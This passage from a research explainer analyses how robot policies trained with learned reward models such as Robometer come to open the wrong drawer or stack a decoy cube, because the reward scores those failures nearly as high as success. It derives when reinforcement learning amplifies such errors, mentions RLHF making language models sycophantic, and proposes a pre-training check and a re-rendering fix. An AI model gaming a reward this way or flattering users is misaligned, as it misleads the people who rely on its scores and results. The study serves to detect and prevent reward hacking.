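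Robometer's recipe penalizes the robot for each step and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In related drawer tests, 73% of real successes passed that threshold, but so did 89% of wrong-object failures. The failures passed it earlier, at step 236 on average compared with step 295 for the successes, so pulling the wrong drawer also led to a smaller total penalty. However, Liang and colleagues reported that a policy trained with Robometer on a real arm learned to avoid moving the wrong object, so the problem doesn't arise on every task.

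A second starting policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards, showed a smaller effect. Robometer raised its success by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a true reward lowered those failures by 1.6. Training had mostly taught the arm to open drawers, but not which one to open. Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 302 "other failures" became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

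### The policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then ran policies from the main experiment on a real robot arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. The policies had no further training, and each row of the table covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 13 | 10 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 | 29 |
| Trained on true completion | 24 | 12 |

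Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with Robometer, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The two trained policies differed by only three successful trials, so success counts alone would give little reason to prefer one over the other.

### Why both usual checks passed

Teams commonly check that a reward model scores successes higher than failures, and that success rises during training. The first check usually uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 on average for random scores and 1 when every success scores higher than every failure.

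On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. But between successes and wrong-object failures, the figure was 0.539, hardly better than guessing. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of each kind of failure. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, and successes were easy to separate from the others:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

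The overall AUROC obscures Robometer's mistakes on wrong-object failures, because the arm opened the wrong drawer in only a few attempts and achieved almost nothing in many others. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

The CriticHack experiments also rescored stored attempts with different instructions. Robometer's scores fell almost to zero with "pick up the cup", so it was using the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer detected that a drawer was being opened but not whether it was the one named in the instruction. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, by a smaller margin.

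The check on success passed because success did rise. This makes the problem harder to notice than in the nut-assembly task that Gumbsch and colleagues studied, where the reward rose but the arm never completed the task.

### Which outcomes grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for RL under a KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. If π(τ) is the probability of an attempt τ under the trained policy, π₀(τ) is its probability under the starting policy, and r(τ) is its reward, training maximises

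E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(τ) ln( π(τ)/π₀(τ) )

A large β keeps the policy close to where it began. The best policy follows in three steps:

1. Adding a little probability to attempt τ changes the objective at the rate r(τ) − β ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − β.
2. At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every attempt. Otherwise, moving probability from an attempt with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective.
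3. Therefore ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) equals r(τ)/β plus a constant, which gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β)

Training in effect gives each of the starting policy's attempts a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. When optimisation is weak, 1/β is small and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. If an outcome has a starting share p₀, a mean reward r_c and an overall average reward r_avg to compare with, its new share is approximately

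p₀ × [1 + (r_c − r_avg)/β]

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average of all the attempts, even if it scores lower than success. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models, where it predicts when training on human preferences will make a model agree more often with a user's false beliefs.

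In the main drawer experiment, Robometer's average was 0.32. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. With 1/β = 2, the exact weights give:

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward r | Weight e^(2r) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
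| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Actual training reached about 27% success and 25% wrong-object failures. The calculation above is only an illustration, because it sets 1/β to 2 for convenience and gives each outcome a single mean reward instead of a range of scores. Luo and colleagues used the score of every attempt and chose β to match the measured rise in reward. They predicted increases of 9.7 percentage points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The actual increases across all eight runs together were 10.0 and 10.2.

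The formula predicted the right direction but underestimated the harm. It can only reweight what the starting policy already does, whereas RL can also produce new movements. The drawer training also limited the size of each update instead of penalising distance from the starting policy, so the formula only approximates it.

### When success starts to fall

Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the very highest scores. For the second starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.70 and successes only 0.63. The same simplified calculation, using one mean per outcome, shows what this would do:

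| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 45% | 46% |
| 10 | 40% | 59% |
| 20 | 25% | 75% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both replace low-scoring failures, so a team that stopped halfway would see only improvement. Once few low-scoring failures remain, wrong-object failures can increase only by replacing successes.

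Luo and colleagues observed this decline in a simpler form of training, in which the policy only learned which of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into an unchanged diffusion model. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A second run gave nearly the same result. Shapira and colleagues note that a few undesirable outputs with extremely high rewards can have a similar effect, even if undesirable outputs as a whole have a low average reward.

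### Predictions for stacking cubes

A more demanding test is to predict the effect before training. Luo and colleagues did this with a robot arm that had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. The researchers therefore compared the score for stacking the decoy with the score for stacking the target, rather than with the average score of all attempts.

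Robometer scored a stack higher when the cube came from the lower of two positions in the picture, whichever cube was there. When a nearly red decoy was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that decoy stacks would increase. With the cubes swapped, they predicted no increase.

In a third arrangement, the target was in the upper position and the decoy was nearly red in some attempts and blue in others. Robometer gave blue decoys low scores, and the policy chose positions in much the same way whatever the decoy's colour. The average score across both colours was higher for the target's position, so the researchers again predicted no increase in decoy stacks.

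| Target position | Decoy | Predicted change in decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Nearly red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Lower | Nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Upper | Nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right, and the size of the changes makes this the best evidence for the explanation. The same reward model, task and algorithm produced a policy that usually stacked the wrong cube or one that never did, depending on where the cubes lay. In the two layouts without an increase, success rose above 80%, so a good result in one layout is weak evidence that the reward is safe in another.

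The result also shows that the method depends on choosing the right comparison. In the swapped layout, decoy stacks averaged about 0.52, well above the overall average of 0.34, so the rule for drawers would have wrongly predicted an increase. To use the method on a new task, a team has to know which of the policy's behaviours replace one another, and it can get that wrong.

### A check before training

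The same reasoning gives a test that a team can run before RL:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

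The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in CriticHack, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It gave the right answer in all nine studies where the researchers trained the full policy. They made seven of these predictions before training and two afterwards. Several studies shared a task and a starting policy, so the results amount to fewer than nine independent confirmations. On videos of the real arm before RL, wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

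The gap between the mean score of wrong-object failures and the overall mean score also tracked changes in those failures better than AUROC did. Across the drawer runs that chose among fixed noise sequences, the gap had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured change, compared with only 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

The labels in step 2 have to come from a source other than the reward model. Moya and colleagues prove that, for a fixed automatic checker, the attempts, scores and policy updates recorded during training aren't enough to determine whether the checker is accepting errors, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. A simulator can provide the labels, and for a real robot a person can provide them by watching one batch of videos.

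The check also covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. If the gripper never blocks the camera before training, that behaviour has no mean score, so the check can't show that the policy might learn it during RL.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check gives a warning, Luo and colleagues change the reward. After each simulated attempt, they restore the scene at each of the eight moments used as input to Robometer. They put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, leave the robot and the named object where they were, and re-render the images. In the new images, an attempt that opened only the upper drawer appears to have opened nothing.

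This lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training with the new reward gave results close to those with the true reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9. In the stacking layout where training with Robometer had gone badly, decoy stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation with the new reward had 13 wrong-object failures in 120 trials, compared with 29 for policies trained with the original Robometer reward.

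Rendering the scene again without moving anything back didn't help, so the gain comes from resetting the objects. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than that, and training with this rule reduced successes to 25. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer gave middle-drawer attempts a high score for either instruction.

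Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore each moment and move objects separately. A team training on a real robot would have no such simulated copy of the scene. The method also can't correct a mistaken score for the named object, such as a full score for a middle drawer that is only half open. If the arm knocks over a cup on its way to the drawer, the new pictures show the cup standing, so the reward can't discourage the accident. In tasks where other objects matter, a team would need a separate penalty for disturbing them.

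Labels can also correct a reward. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had marked as successes or failures. When they used it as the reward for the second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. This result is as good as the true reward's, but the classifier works for only one task, and its training data included attempts by earlier optimised policies. For general reward models, Luo and colleagues recommend training on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object. Tian and colleagues argue more broadly that reward models need more examples of bad behaviour.

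The experiments cover only two simulated tasks, one of which was repeated on a real arm, and the drawer policies still failed most of the time after training. The results show that the problem can occur with leading reward models and that the scores of early attempts help predict it. They don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary robot training.

### Copied errors and optimised errors

The starting policies show what goes wrong with imitation alone. For stacking, half of the 48 demonstrations placed the target on the block and half placed the decoy. The cloned policy roughly reproduced this split, but it often failed to stack either cube. In 128 test attempts in the layout that later caused trouble, it stacked the target 24 times, the decoy 26 times, and nothing 78 times.

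Nothing in behaviour cloning makes one of these errors more likely because it looks like success. More training on the same demonstrations would bring the policy closer to that even split. RL with a correct reward eliminated the decoy stacks, so RL can repair an error that cloning would preserve. In the same layout, RL with Robometer's reward turned an occasional error into the most common result.

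A team using cloning can therefore learn a lot by inspecting the demonstrations and testing where the policy drifts off course. If it uses a learned reward, it also has to find out which failures the reward model scores too highly, because training will make those failures more common even if they are rare in the data.

### What a KL penalty protects against

Many RL systems start from a cloned policy and penalise distance from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this keeps the reward model's scores more accurate if the reward model learned from the starting policy's behaviour. However, the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

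The penalty works well against behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces. With scores between 0 and 1, the formula can multiply an outcome's share by at most e^(1/β). At 1/β = 2, this is about 7.4, so behaviour that starts at one in 10,000 attempts can't rise above about seven in 10,000. But an outcome that starts at 14%, like the wrong drawer, could in principle reach 55%.

The limit also depends on the scores being bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are relatively common. An enormous mistaken score for one kind of attempt can then outweigh the penalty. Robometer's probability can't exceed 1, so this danger doesn't apply to it.

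A KL penalty limits how far training moves a policy from its starting point, but it doesn't control which behaviors change. In the main drawer experiment, the policies trained on Robometer and on true completion ended almost equally far from the starting policy, with average KL divergences of 2.46 and 2.33 per decision, but only the Robometer policies had learned to open the wrong drawer much more often. The two runs in which success collapsed and wrong-object failures took over also had a small KL penalty. Stopping earlier makes the same change smaller. With the second starting policy, success and wrong-object failures had both risen at every checkpoint.

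The KL penalty has a further weakness when the starting policy is an imitation, because it keeps the robot close to that policy's behavior, including its mistakes. Suppose the demonstrators never pull the upper drawer, but the cloned policy does so by mistake in 14% of attempts. The penalty is measured from the clone, so it does not discourage the robot from making this mistake at the same rate. If the penalty were measured from the demonstrators, the KL divergence would be infinite, because they never pull that drawer.

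Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, develop this point for an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen. In a new situation, this imitator can't rule out actions that the demonstrator would never take, so it gives them some probability, which RL can then increase. They prove that a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward this way while staying fairly close to the imitator, however safe the demonstrator was. Their proof concerns systems far more capable than a robot arm opening drawers, and their experiment with a language model produced bad behaviour but nothing catastrophic. As an alternative, they propose starting from an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do, but they had no practical version to test.
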